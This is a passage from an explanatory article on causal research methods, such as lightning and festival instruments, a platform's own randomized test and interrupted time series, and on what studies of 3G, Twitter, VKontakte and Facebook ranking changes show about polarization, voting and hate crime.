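The effects by party are much larger, partly because every county contains supporters of both parties, whose changes offset each other. But Melnikov warns that people may also have changed party after getting 3G. Suppose that 40 of 100 Democrats are liberal, and 10 of the other 60 start calling themselves independents. The liberal share of Democrats rises from 40% to 44%, even though nobody's views have changed.

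If moderates left both parties, Democrats would become more liberal, Republicans more conservative and independents more moderate. The table shows this pattern. Melnikov found similar results when grouping people by their last presidential vote, but many of those votes also came after 3G arrived. The county estimates avoid this problem, so they are more reliable.

Even the county results are less clear for Republican counties. In Melnikov's event study, views in Democratic and swing counties began to change only after 3G arrived. Four years later, the liberal share had risen by an estimated 3.0 points with the standard method, but by only 1.0 with a newer method that allows effects to differ. In Republican counties, people became more liberal and less conservative in the later years, the opposite of what we would expect from the abstract. Melnikov reports this in a footnote and suggests that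 large changes among Democrats there outweighed smaller changes among Republicans.

The results also depend on whether the analysis controls for permanent differences between ZIP codes. The main equation controls only for those between counties. If the more urban and liberal ZIP codes within a county got 3G first, 3G could seem to increase liberal views. When Melnikov controlled for ZIP code differences too, the liberal shift in Democratic counties disappeared (−0.2 points), while Republican counties became 1.0 point less liberal and 1.1 points more conservative. The two kinds of county still diverged, but because of changes in the Republican ones. Melnikov cautions that this version demands a lot of the data, since the average ZIP code had only about five respondents a year.

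Other data are more consistent with growing division. After 3G arrived, support for gay marriage rose by 3.7 points in Democratic-leaning counties and fell by 3.3 in Republican-leaning ones. The Republican share of the House vote rose by 4.5 points in Republican-leaning counties and fell by 2.6 in Democratic-leaning ones, although the fall was significant only at the 10% level. Measuring polarization as the share of residents who agree with their county's dominant party, Melnikov calculates that 3G explains 11.3% of the increase in polarization of political views and 37.7% of the increase in polarization of voting.

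### What the lightning instrument adds

A county's average lightning rate is constant over time, so by itself it cannot predict when 3G arrived. Melnikov therefore multiplied it by time. The first stage tests whether coverage grew more slowly in counties with more lightning, and the reduced form tests whether political views there also changed more slowly.

| | Counties Obama lost | Counties Obama won |
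|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Conservative or very conservative | Liberal or very liberal |
| First stage | −0.438 | −0.106 |
| Reduced form | −0.017 | −0.003 |
| Estimated effect of full 3G coverage | +3.8 points | +2.5 points |
| Difference-in-differences estimate, also adjusting for 2G | +0.1 points | +1.1 points |

In the counties Obama lost, dividing −0.017 by −0.438 gives 0.039, or 3.8 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points. Melnikov says that the lightning results confirm the main analysis, and the effects are in the same direction. But for conservative views in Republican counties, the lightning method gives an effect of 3.8 points, while the main analysis gives almost none.

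Both estimates could be right if 3G had unusually large effects on compliers. The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* notes that lightning is unlikely to determine whether a large, prosperous city gets mobile internet, because protecting the equipment there is always worth the cost, so the compliers are in poorer and more marginal places. Guriev and colleagues suggest that people in such places are less informed and therefore easier to influence.

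Another possibility is that lightning affects politics in other ways, which would inflate the estimate. Lal and colleagues found that instruments gave larger estimates than ordinary regressions in 68 of 70 political science designs, and they attribute the difference mostly to a combination of weak instruments and failed assumptions.

### Other ways that lightning could affect politics

*Rain, rain, go away* (Mellon, 2025) reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Each is a possible violation of the exclusion restriction. For example, if rain affects both income and election turnout, a study that uses rain as an instrument for income may be measuring the effect of turnout instead. Mellon also calculated how large such violations could be and found many big enough to overturn published results.

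A weather instrument may still be valid even if weather is linked to many other variables, because a variable causes bias only if it also affects the outcome being studied, and by enough to matter. In Melnikov's design, the variable would also have to make political views change at a different rate in stormy counties, since the analysis already removes permanent differences between counties.

Some of the alternatives are serious, though. According to the World Bank post, researchers have already used lightning as an instrument for power cuts, landline telephones, computers, 2G and internet use in general. Lelkes and colleagues mention it as an instrument for broadband. If lightning also slowed the spread of home broadband, which the study does not list as a control variable, Melnikov's estimate may include the effect of broadband as well as 3G.

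Melnikov's measure of lightning could create another problem because it weights strikes by population, so a densely populated county scores higher than a sparse one with identical storms. Dense counties probably got 3G early and had less room for later growth, which could produce a negative first stage even if lightning never damaged a mast. If suburban Republican counties were also becoming less conservative for other reasons, the reduced form would be negative too. Melnikov adjusts for separate yearly changes in four groups of counties by population size, which removes some of this influence but perhaps not all.

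Nearby counties also tend to have similar weather and similar political trends. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) used simulations of rainfall to show that standard tests can find a nonexistent effect up to 99% of the time in such cases. The same could happen with lightning multiplied by time. US lightning is concentrated in the Southeast, so any political trend particular to that region could look like an effect of slow 3G expansion.

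### How the study responds to these concerns

Melnikov's best-known check uses 2G, the previous generation of mobile networks, as a placebo, because people could call and text with it but could not actively browse the internet. If phone masts went up in places that were already polarizing, or if calls and texts changed people's views, 2G coverage should also have predicted those views. It did not, and the estimates were fairly precise, mostly within half a point of zero.

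Melnikov also found that future 3G coverage did not predict current views. The arrival of 3G did not change migration between counties, and it had no detectable short-term effect on income, unemployment or the use of food assistance. To make the lightning comparison fairer, the analysis allows for different trends in counties with high mountains or large uninhabited areas.

The 2G, migration and income tests are useful checks on the difference-in-differences result, but they concern what happens when coverage arrives. They do not test whether lightning affects politics by other routes. For example, storms could slow a county's home broadband whether or not 2G affects political views.

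A more direct test, which Lal and colleagues recommend, is to repeat the reduced form in places where the instrument cannot change the exposure. Researchers could use ZIP codes that already had full 3G coverage in 2008, where lightning could not have worked through 3G. If views there still changed more slowly in stormy counties, the exclusion restriction would be in doubt. These ZIP codes are probably mostly urban, so a reassuring result might not apply to rural areas.

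Researchers could also test the instrument on an outcome that 3G could not have affected, which *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) calls a negative control. Political views from before 3G would be a natural choice. A study of mobile phones and protest in Africa, described in the World Bank post, ran a similar test and found no relationship between lightning and protests before mobile phones arrived.

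### Why these studies do not isolate social media

Like the broadband estimate, an estimate for 3G combines the effects of everything people do online. In Melnikov's browsing data, people spent about 24 more minutes online a day after 3G arrived if they lived in counties Obama had won, and 33 more if they lived in counties he had lost. YouTube's share of website visits rose in both groups of counties. In the counties Obama had lost, the share going to websites known for misinformation also rose, while the shares of five of seven major news sites fell.

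The total effect of 3G is roughly a sum:

effect of 3G = (change in social media use × its effect) + (change in news reading × its effect) + (all other changes × their effects)

An instrument gives an estimate of the total on the left, which is not enough to work out the separate effects on the right. If 3G increased polarization by 1 point, social media might have contributed nothing, the whole point, or 3 points while other uses of the internet reduced polarization by 2.

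The calculation is even harder when an instrument increases some activities and reduces others. *Interpreting Instrumental Variable Estimands with Unobserved Treatment Heterogeneity* (2022) explains that the effects of the reduced activities then count negatively in the estimate. After 3G arrived, Twitter's share of visits rose and Facebook's fell in counties Obama had won, while the opposite happened in counties he had lost. An estimate of "the effect of social media" from these data would therefore combine different changes in different places.

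Mobile internet can also change politics for people who don't use social media. *Mobile Broadband and the Decline of Incumbency Advantage* (Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that mobile internet helped challengers raise money and improved voters' knowledge of candidates. A better-funded challenger may run more television ads, which reach people without smartphones.

Differences between age groups don't show whether social media caused the polarization either. Melnikov found that 3G increased polarization mainly among people over 40, while younger people became less conservative wherever they lived. Older people tend to be less active online, so we would not expect this pattern if polarization simply increased with time on social media. But older people may use different platforms than younger people, read different content or respond to it differently.

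Feed ranking is even less directly connected to infrastructure costs. For most of Melnikov's study period, Twitter did not yet have its ranking algorithm. To estimate the effect of ranking, researchers would need something that changed the order of posts for people with the same internet connection and platform.

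## Using accidents of early adoption and platforms' own tests as instruments

To study a single platform, researchers need an instrument that changes how many people use it, or what they see on it, without changing their internet connection. They have used accidents in a platform's early days, such as where its first users came from, and randomized tests that companies ran for their own purposes.

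### Why an early accident can last

People join a social network mostly because their friends are on it. Suppose ten residents of one town happen to hear about a new platform at an event, and nobody from a similar town does. Friends of the ten join, and then their friends, while anyone who opens an account in the second town finds nobody to talk to. Several years later, 30% of the first town and 20% of the second may have accounts, even though both towns were equally interested at first.

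Early users tend to be young, educated and urban, and the places they live differ from other places in ways that affect politics. Researchers therefore look for similar people who, because of timing, missed the accident that drew those users in, and control for where people live.

### Twitter and the 2007 festival

In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used South by Southwest, an annual festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. Twitter was a year old and almost unknown when the March 2007 festival began. The company put screens in the hallways and let visitors join by text message, and Twitter's monthly growth rate quadrupled. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

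The researchers could not get a list of who attended, so they collected the 658,240 accounts that followed the festival on Twitter in January 2019 and used the profiles to work out each person's county and the month they joined. The instrument is the number of followers in a county who joined in March 2007. The analysis controls for the number who joined in 2006, since those people were also interested in the festival but the 2007 event could not have led them to sign up.

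Of 3,065 counties, 108 had followers from March 2007 only, 20 had followers from 2006 only, and 47 had both. The first two groups were similar in age, race, education, past voting and Fox News viewership.

In the first stage, 10% more followers from March 2007 predicted 5.2% more Twitter users in 2014–15, while followers from 2006 made no detectable difference. Because the researchers used the logarithm of the number of followers plus one, a county with one such follower should have about 44% more Twitter users than a similar county with none. That is a large difference to attribute to one person, but each follower probably represents several early users, since many people at the festival would not have followed its account or given a location.

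The reduced-form coefficient for Trump's 2016 vote share was −0.011. Dividing it by the first-stage coefficient of 0.523 gives −0.021, so 10% more Twitter users lowered Trump's share by about 0.2 percentage points. The result for 2020 was almost the same.

### Elections before Twitter mattered

If the festival affected votes only through Twitter, the instrument should not predict the results of elections held before many people used Twitter. The table shows the estimated effect of 10% more Twitter users (measured in 2014–15) on the Republican vote share in each presidential election.

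| Election | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2004 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2008 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2016 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| 2020 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

None of the first four estimates is statistically significant, individually or jointly, but all four are negative, which suggests that these counties may already have leaned slightly towards the Democrats. The average for 2016 and 2020 differs clearly from the average for the earlier years (*P* = 0.002). Measured against that earlier average instead of zero, the 2016 effect is about 0.13 points.

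The estimate also depends heavily on the control variables. With controls only for population, region and followers from 2006, it is −0.072, more than three times the final figure. Adjusting for demographic and economic differences accounts for most of the reduction in size. Fujiwara and colleagues calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter about seven times as much as the measured ones to reduce the remaining effect to zero. That is reassuring, but differences in towns' early Twitter use are clearly less reliable than random assignment.

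Other checks are more convincing. The instrument did not predict any presidential result back to 1924. The researchers also repeated the analysis with followers of five other festivals, including one in Austin, and these followers predicted neither later Twitter use nor votes. They found no significant effect on elections to Congress, although those estimates are less precise. An unmeasured difference between counties could therefore explain the results only if it reduced votes for Trump in particular, and not for Republicans generally.

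### The persuasion rate

A fall of 0.2 points is larger than it sounds because only about a quarter of American adults used Twitter. To compare media with different audiences, researchers often calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people convinced by a message out of those it reached who did not already agree with it. If a channel reaches 100 voters, 60 of whom already support its candidate, and convinces 4 of the other 40, its persuasion rate is 10%.

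For 2016, Fujiwara and colleagues multiply the estimated effect by turnout, and divide by the share of adults on Twitter and the share of votes that did not go to Trump:

0.021 × 0.55 ÷ (0.25 × 0.54) = 0.086, or 8.6%

The last number is debatable. By the usual definition, it should be the share of people still to be convinced, here those who would otherwise have voted for Trump. Using 0.46 instead gives 10%.

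The calculation also assumes that voters used Twitter as much as other adults, and that joining Twitter affected only the new user's own vote. If three in ten users also passed on what they had read to another voter, the rate per person would fall from 8.6% to 6.6% (8.6 ÷ 1.3). Persuasion rates therefore allow rough comparisons at best. For Fox News, Fujiwara and colleagues cite one estimate of 11.6% and another of 27% to 58%.

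They also calculate that 30% more Twitter users would have lowered Trump's vote share by 0.63 percentage points, more than his winning margins in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016. But the design compares counties with each other, so it leaves out anything that affected all of them, such as television coverage of Trump's tweets. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which means the calculation does not show that Twitter nearly made Trump lose the election.

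### What a change among moderates says about polarization

Survey data suggest that the effect came mainly from people without strong party loyalties. Independents were about 0.7 percentage points less likely to vote for Trump where their county had 10% more Twitter users, while committed partisans hardly changed. Since Twitter might affect who calls themselves an independent, Fujiwara and colleagues also grouped counties by their earlier election results. They found an effect on the 2016 vote only in counties that neither party had won consistently between 2000 and 2012.

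This is evidence of persuasion, but it is consistent with either more or less polarization. An independent who shifts from slightly preferring Trump to slightly preferring Clinton is no further from the centre, but another who comes to despise Trump's supporters may cast the same vote.

The study's approval ratings from the 2016 primaries come a bit closer to measuring affective polarization. With 10% more Twitter users, approval of Trump fell by about 0.4 points among Republicans and did not change significantly among Democrats. Approval of Clinton rose by about 0.2 points in both parties. The parties therefore disagreed slightly less about Trump and about as much as before about Clinton. These ratings are of politicians, not ordinary voters, but they show no sign that Twitter widened the gap between the parties.

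### Hate crime and the same festival

In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) used the festival to study anti-Muslim hate crimes recorded by the FBI, which roughly doubled around the time of Trump's first presidential campaign. They estimated whether these crimes rose more in counties where the festival had increased Twitter use.

According to the 2022 version of the study, one standard deviation more Twitter use led to a 32% larger increase in hate crime. The instrument did not predict changes in hate crime before the campaign, and counties whose festival followers had joined earlier saw no extra rise. The effect was larger where hate crime was already more common, so Müller and Schwarz suggested that social media can amplify existing hatred.

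The FBI recorded at most a few hundred anti-Muslim hate crimes a year, so most counties had none in a typical year. The police also miss many such crimes, and a county with more Twitter users might have become better at reporting them. In national survey data, Müller and Schwarz found no significant change in how often victims said they had reported hate crimes, but this can't rule out a change in particular counties.

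Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, reproduced the 32% result. The relationship was weaker when they gave more weight to more populous counties, and stronger in urban areas. Their work makes a coding error unlikely, but it doesn't test the instrument independently because it uses the same festival.

Müller and Schwarz also used the days Trump played golf as an instrument for what people saw on Twitter. He played on more than 90 days in 2017, and on those days he tended to tweet more about Muslims, though not more overall. The tweets about Muslims that golf days predicted were followed by more hate crimes and more mentions of Muslims on cable news. But more than two thirds of the golf days fell on weekends, when people have more free time and news programmes differ, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounts for the day of the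 week.

Twitter may have turned some moderates against Trump and encouraged a few people to attack Muslims. Neither study measured how far apart ordinary Democrats and Republicans were, so these findings don't show that Twitter increased polarization between them.

### VKontakte and its founder's classmates

The idea of using early adopters as an instrument came from research on VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account personally. Friends and relatives in the students' hometowns then joined, so VK got an early start there.

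Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, counted how many students from each of 625 cities belonged to Durov's five-year age group at the university. They controlled for the numbers in the next older and next younger groups, because a city that always sends many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways. The remaining variation is a few students per city, since almost every city had fewer than 40 in each group.

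Enikolopov and colleagues studied protests against fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. They estimated that 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The abstract gives the first figure as 4.6%, which would be a much smaller effect of 0.6 percentage points, since only 13.4% of the cities had a protest.

VK increased protest without increasing polarization. It increased votes for the government, and a survey taken weeks before the election showed no increase in disapproval of the government or support for the opposition. Residents of cities with more VK users were less likely to say they were ready to protest. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made it easier for people who were already unhappy to organise. Consistent with this, there was less protest in larger cities when users were split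 between VK and Facebook and could not easily reach each other.

### The correction to the VKontakte study

Three years later, the researchers discovered that the coordinates of 58 cities were wrong. The errors affected two control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023, *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*).

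With the correct distances, the instrument hardly predicts VK use. The first-stage coefficient falls from 0.132 to 0.029, and the *F*-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, falls from 11 to 0.7. Researchers often consider an instrument weak if its *F*-statistic is below about 10. The estimated effect of VK on protest becomes so imprecise that the data are compatible with almost any value.

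Enikolopov and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, because the two corrected distances have a correlation of 0.98 and so are hard to separate. They show that the original result returns if they keep only one distance or add random noise to one of them. They prefer to use driving distances, which make the instrument stronger than in the original article.

The technical explanation is doubtful because two nearly identical controls make each other's coefficients hard to estimate, but don't by themselves reduce a third variable's coefficient. In the first stage, the coefficient shrank while its standard error stayed at about 0.04. Together, the two distances show whether a city is closer to Saint Petersburg or to Moscow, and the corrected analysis finds more VK users in cities closer to Saint Petersburg. Those cities could also have sent more students to the university there. Adding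 noise to one distance would hide this difference, so the original result would return whichever explanation was right.

Driving distances are a more reasonable solution, since students mostly travelled by land. But the finding then depends on which of two sensible distance measures the researchers choose. One result held with the corrected straight-line distances: cities that sent more students in Durov's age group, and not in the others, still had more protests. Without a clear first stage, however, there is little basis for attributing this to VK.

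### Xenophobia and earlier nationalism

Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) used the same student networks to study xenophobia. According to Müller and Schwarz's summary of the results, the part of VK use explained by connections to its founder predicted xenophobic attitudes and ethnic hate crimes. Hate crimes increased in cities where nationalist feeling had already been strong.

To find a pattern like this, researchers estimate an interaction:

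hate crime = *a* + *b* × VK use + *c* × (VK use × earlier nationalism) + controls + error

If *b* is close to zero and *c* is positive, VK increases hate crime only where nationalism was already high. The equation contains two terms that depend on VK use, so it needs two instruments, usually the number of students in Durov's age group and that number multiplied by earlier nationalism. Researchers must also use a measure of nationalism from before VK existed, such as old election results, because VK could have changed nationalism afterwards.

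An average across all cities would hide such a difference. If VK had no effect in nine cities and caused ten extra hate crimes in the tenth, the average would be one extra hate crime per city. The finding also resembles the American one, where Twitter's effect was larger in counties that already had more hate crime. But if this study used the same faulty distances as controls, its first stage may also depend on them and needs to be checked.

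### When researchers reuse an instrument

Researchers have now used the festival as an instrument to study both votes and hate crimes, and Durov's classmates to study protests, votes, xenophobia and hate crimes. If an instrument affected one of these outcomes, that outcome could in turn have affected the others. How much this matters depends on whether the instrument affected the first outcome through the platform.

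Suppose that 10% more Twitter users lower Trump's vote share by 0.20 points, and that 0.05 of those points come from voters shocked by local hate crimes. If Twitter caused the hate crimes, its total effect is still 0.20 points. But direct persuasion by tweets accounts for only 0.15 points, so a persuasion rate calculated from the full 0.20 is too high.

Now suppose that festival visitors went home and founded technology companies, which attracted young liberal workers and lowered Trump's share by 0.05 points. Because this effect did not come through Twitter, it violates the exclusion restriction, and Twitter's true effect is 0.15.

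Reuse is most damaging when researchers use one instrument for different causes. A researcher might use the festival as an instrument for hate crimes to estimate their effect on voting. This would fail even if both existing studies were right, because the festival also affects votes through people reading tweets. Mellon found that rain has the same problem as an instrument.

Studies that use the same instrument can share the same error. If the 108 counties with followers from March 2007 differ from other counties by chance, that difference may affect every outcome researchers examine. Two significant results based on the festival are therefore weaker evidence than two from unrelated instruments. And if researchers test 20 outcomes that Twitter does not affect, they should expect about one to be significant at the 5% level.

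Earlier findings can sometimes help, though. One concern about the election study was that the festival might have brought only liberals to Twitter. Fujiwara and colleagues point to the hate-crime result as evidence that the platform eventually reached people on the far right in these counties too.

### A company's own test as an instrument

A researcher with access to a company's records can use one of its randomized tests as an instrument, so they don't have to argue that the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable.

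In *Social News and Civic Engagement*, Solomon Messing used a Facebook test from 2012. For 72 days before the presidential election, Facebook moved posts with links to news sites slightly higher in the feeds of 1.12 million randomly chosen US users. Another 560,000 kept the ordinary feed. The links all came from users' friends, so the test changed the order of posts but not whom people followed.

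Messing first trained a model to distinguish political news from sports, entertainment and other soft content. Facebook's records then showed which items appeared in each user's top three positions. People with the boosted feed saw 40% more political news in those positions. After the election, Facebook invited most of the users to take a survey, and about 12,300 responded.

Among people with the boosted feed, 70.9% said they had voted, compared with 68.9% of the others. Messing divided this difference by the change in exposure and estimated that seeing twice as much political news raised reported turnout by 5.5 points. This is an extrapolation, because the test did not come close to doubling exposure.

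Independents with the boosted feed also gave answers slightly closer to the Democratic position on issues such as gun control and abortion, while partisans' answers did not detectably change. The boosted feed had no significant effect on thermometer ratings of the candidates, Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Like the festival study, the test provides evidence that people in the middle were persuaded, but not that hostility between the parties grew.

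Only 1% of those invited answered the survey, and they were more politically engaged than other users. People with the boosted feed were about 3% more likely to respond, a difference that could be due to chance. If all those extra respondents had voted, they would account for up to half of the 2-point difference in turnout. Messing calls the results highly preliminary and warns that the real effects may be much smaller.

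Facebook's random assignment of users does not guarantee that the test satisfies the exclusion restriction, although the chapter gives it as the reason the restriction holds. The boost also moved up sports and entertainment articles, and pushed down friends' photos and personal updates. If seeing fewer holiday photos made people spend less time on Facebook and more time following the campaign, the calculation would wrongly attribute the effects of that change to the political news.

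The simple difference in outcomes between the two feeds avoids this problem because it measures the effect of boosting news links, by whatever route, on survey respondents. This effect is often more useful to know than the effect of reading one more political story, because a company can change its ranking but cannot decide what people read.

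## Estimating the effect of a change in ranking or interface

Companies usually change a feed for all users and seldom disclose who received the new version first. Without a known group of unexposed users, researchers can compare the platform only with its own past, usually in an interrupted time series.

### How an interrupted time series works

Imagine that political posts make up 20% of what a platform's users see just before it changes its ranking, and that this share had been rising by 0.1 percentage points a week for a year. A researcher would take five steps:

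1. Find the date when the change reached users, preferably before looking at the outcome.
2. Fit a model to the earlier period. Here it is a straight line that rises by 0.1 points a week.
3. Extend the line to forecast what would have happened without the change. Ten weeks later, the forecast is 21%.
4. Subtract the forecast from the observed share. If the observed share is 23%, the estimated effect is 2 points.
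5. Repeat the analysis on false dates from the earlier period, when the true effect is zero. If those estimates are often as large as 2 points, the real one means little.

Comparing averages would be misleading. The share averaged about 17.4% over the year before the change, so the researcher would estimate an effect of 5.6 points, most of it due to the existing trend.

Many researchers fit both periods in a single regression. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, used this one on daily data:

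*Y*(*t*) = *β*0 + *β*1 × time + *β*2 × after + *β*3 × time since the change + day-of-week terms + error

Here *β*1 is the trend before the change, *β*2 is the jump at the change and *β*3 is the change in the trend. A jump of 1 point, followed by extra growth of 0.1 points a week, would also produce an effect of 2 points after ten weeks.

Neighbouring days or weeks resemble each other, and an analysis that ignores this will look far more precise than it is. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found a correlation of about 0.985 between one week's reactions to Facebook posts and the next week's. With a correlation that high, the roughly 475 weeks in their data can be used to estimate the average only about as precisely as four independent weeks could.

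Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they extend. If the estimated slope is wrong by 0.02 points a week, the forecast is off by 0.2 points after ten weeks and by about 4 points after four years.

### Choosing a date for a gradual change

Platforms introduce many changes gradually. Suppose a new ranking system adds 4 points to the political share once everyone has it, but the company starts with a quarter of users. The overall share will jump by only 1 point at first, and the rest of the effect will look like a slow trend that could have other causes. If the company discloses what fraction of users have the new system each week, researchers can use that fraction in place of the "after" variable in the regression. Otherwise they can leave out the rollout period, but they then have to forecast further ahead from the data before the change.

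*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a writing tool that the platform tested for about six months before the full launch. The researchers used the start of testing as the date of the change. They did not know how the tested versions differed from the final one, so they could not have interpreted a break in the data at the launch.

### Better forecasts

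A straight line is a crude forecast for political content, which surges before elections. A Bayesian structural time-series model builds the forecast from several parts:

*Y*(*t*) = trend(*t*) + season(*t*) + coefficients × predictors(*t*) + error

The model combines a trend that can drift, a seasonal pattern that repeats every week or year, and predictors, which are other series that moved with the outcome before the change. After being fitted to the period before the change, the model simulates thousands of courses the outcome could have taken without it. If the political share in week ten is between 20% and 22% in 95% of the simulations, and the observed share is 23%, the 95% interval for the effect is 1 to 3 percentage points.

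This interval is valid only if the change did not affect the predictors. A yearly seasonal term also doesn't capture elections, which come every two or four years.

A synthetic control uses other platforms, countries or topics in place of a trend. The researcher chooses weights, usually positive and adding up to 1, so that the weighted mix matches the exposed platform before the change:

effect(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − [*w*1 × *Y*1(*t*) + *w*2 × *Y*2(*t*) + …]

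For example, political posts might make up 20% of content on Facebook, 24% on X and 14% on Reddit. A mix of 60% X and 40% Reddit also gives 20%, and the researcher would check that this mix had closely matched Facebook for a year or more. If the shares on X and Reddit then rise to 26% and 16% during an election campaign, the mix rises to 22%. If Facebook's share is then 25%, the effect is 3 points. This excludes the campaign's influence, provided the campaign affected all three platforms in the same way.

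Platforms often change their rules at the same time. In the two months before the 2020 US election, Facebook and Twitter each updated their election policies twice, and TikTok and Pinterest introduced new ones, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Evaluating Platform Election-Related Speech Policies* (2020). Users who dislike one platform's new feed may also move to another, which changes the comparison between the platforms.

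### Facebook's changes in 2016, 2018 and 2021

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) uses Bayesian structural time-series models to study three changes to Facebook's ranking. In June 2016 the company prioritised posts from friends and family. In January 2018 it introduced "Meaningful Social Interactions", which favoured posts that started conversations and showed fewer posts from public pages. In early 2021 it began reducing political and news content.

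The researchers recruited 1,115 American users, who donated lists of the public pages and groups they followed. They collected 193 million posts that a random tenth of those pages and groups published between January 2012 and July 2023, and used a language model to label each English or Spanish post as political or not.

| Change | Political share of posts | Number of political posts |
|---|---|---|
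| June 2016 | No significant change over two years, +9.1% over four | +4.2% over one year |
| January 2018 | +15.5% over one year, +22.1% over four | Less than 1% |
| Early 2021 | No significant change | −0.4% to −0.6% |

These percentages are relative to the forecast. If the forecast share was 18%, the study's average for the decade, a 15.5% rise would take it to 20.8%, not 33.5%. Each figure is also cumulative. The 22.1% covers the first four years together, so the effect in the last three must have averaged about 24%.

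### Published posts cannot show what the feed filtered out

Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2018 change filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, while political posts remained because they provoke discussion. But their data contain everything the followed pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. If a page published two political posts and eight others each week, and Facebook stopped showing the other eight, the political share of what followers saw from that page would rise from 20% to 100%, but in this dataset it would stay at 20%.

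Weighting each post by how many people saw it could in principle solve the problem. The study's weights adjust only for users' age, gender and ethnicity, so that the sample resembles the population, and use no data on views or engagement.

The results instead suggest a change in what was posted. If the number of political posts stayed the same and their share rose by 15.5%, the total number of posts must have been about 13% below the forecast. With an initial political share of 18%, that means about 16% fewer non-political posts. Shops, bands and hobby groups may have posted less because Facebook was showing their posts to fewer people. That would still be an effect of the ranking change, but a different one from filtering.

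Publishers can also change what they write. *How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (Goddard, 2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Facebook's researchers found publishers and political parties had shifted their posts towards outrage and sensationalism after the 2018 change. Counting political posts would miss most of this shift, because an angry post about taxes and a calm one are both political.

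Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that they measure potential exposure and that their results are evidence of direction more than precise estimates. Even the direction is uncertain, for several reasons:

- The four years after January 2018 include the midterm elections, the pandemic, the 2020 presidential election and the start of the 2021 ranking change.
- The share rose significantly after the 2016 change only in windows longer than two years, by which time the 2018 change had taken place. The later change may have caused the whole rise.
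- The model's predictors include overall activity levels. If the 2018 change led pages to post less, it also changed this predictor, and the forecast is no longer a forecast without the change.
- Zaman and colleagues mention placebo tests but do not report the results.

The findings for 2021 are even harder to interpret. The forecast could detect a 0.5% fall in the number of political posts only if it were accurate to within about half a percent over a year or more. Such accuracy is hard to believe for a period that began weeks after the attack on the US Capitol. The appendix also reports that exposure to political content fell for almost every demographic group, including by 13.15% in 2022 among people aged 65 and over, which is hard to reconcile with no significant change overall.

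### Reactions to news

Talaga and colleagues studied the 2021 change with data closer to what people saw. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations and the 7.9 billion reactions to them, such as likes. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions per post fell by 78%, while the outlets published about as much as before. A study of only the published posts would have missed almost all of this decline, which may be one reason Zaman and colleagues found so little.

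The gradual rollout may be another. Meta announced the policy and began testing it on 10 February 2021, then expanded the tests in August. It extended the policy to more users from May 2022 and had applied it globally by 24 July 2022. An analysis that treats early 2021 as the start compares the forecast with a year in which many users still had the old feed.

Talaga and colleagues did not choose a date in advance. They used an algorithm to find points at which the level or trend of reactions changed, which gave 11 points, and then looked for events around those times. Two of the drops after the policy began were individually significant, one of 34% around April 2022 and another of 39% around June 2023.

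This method makes it easy to find a matching event, because the researchers' list of Facebook and Meta policy announcements has 399 entries over about nine years, more than three a month. The match for the first drop is also imperfect. The drop's likely date range ends on 22 May 2022, two days before the expansion they link it to, although Meta may have started the expansion before announcing it.

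The 78% fall also depends on the starting point. Reactions averaged 2,397 per post from April 2020 to March 2021, a period that included the pandemic and a presidential election, and then fell to a low of about 520. The fall is 66% if measured from the previous two years, which were quieter and averaged 1,551 reactions per post.

To separate the policy from a general decline in activity, Talaga and colleagues compared the news outlets with 21 pages belonging to companies and sports leagues, such as Walmart and the NFL. This is a difference-in-differences on a ratio scale:

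relative effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (other pages after ÷ other pages before)

Reactions to news fell to 0.22 of their earlier level, while reactions to the other pages rose to 1.78 times theirs. The ratio of these two changes is 0.12, a relative fall of 88%. But if Facebook filled the limited space in the feed with posts about football when it removed news, the policy also affected the comparison pages, and the 88% counts part of the effect twice. The 78% fall in news reactions alone avoids this double counting.

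The evidence for the policy's effect on visibility is still fairly strong. Facebook's US user numbers and visits to the outlets' own websites stayed roughly stable, and reactions rose again around the time Meta ended the policy in January 2025.

### Local party pages

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the 2018 change using posts by local party organisations. In the first half of 2019, Facebook users shared local Republican parties' posts 1,684,586 times, twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). The Democratic parties had posted more often.

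Reuning and colleagues used Twitter as a comparison. Greater enthusiasm among Republicans should have raised engagement on both platforms, but engagement rose only on Facebook, as Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). The timing is less convincing, because the rise came in autumn 2018, several months after Facebook announced the change and during the midterm campaign. Local Republican activists may also have organised mainly on Facebook. Reuning said the researchers could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

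### Attitudes after the 2018 change

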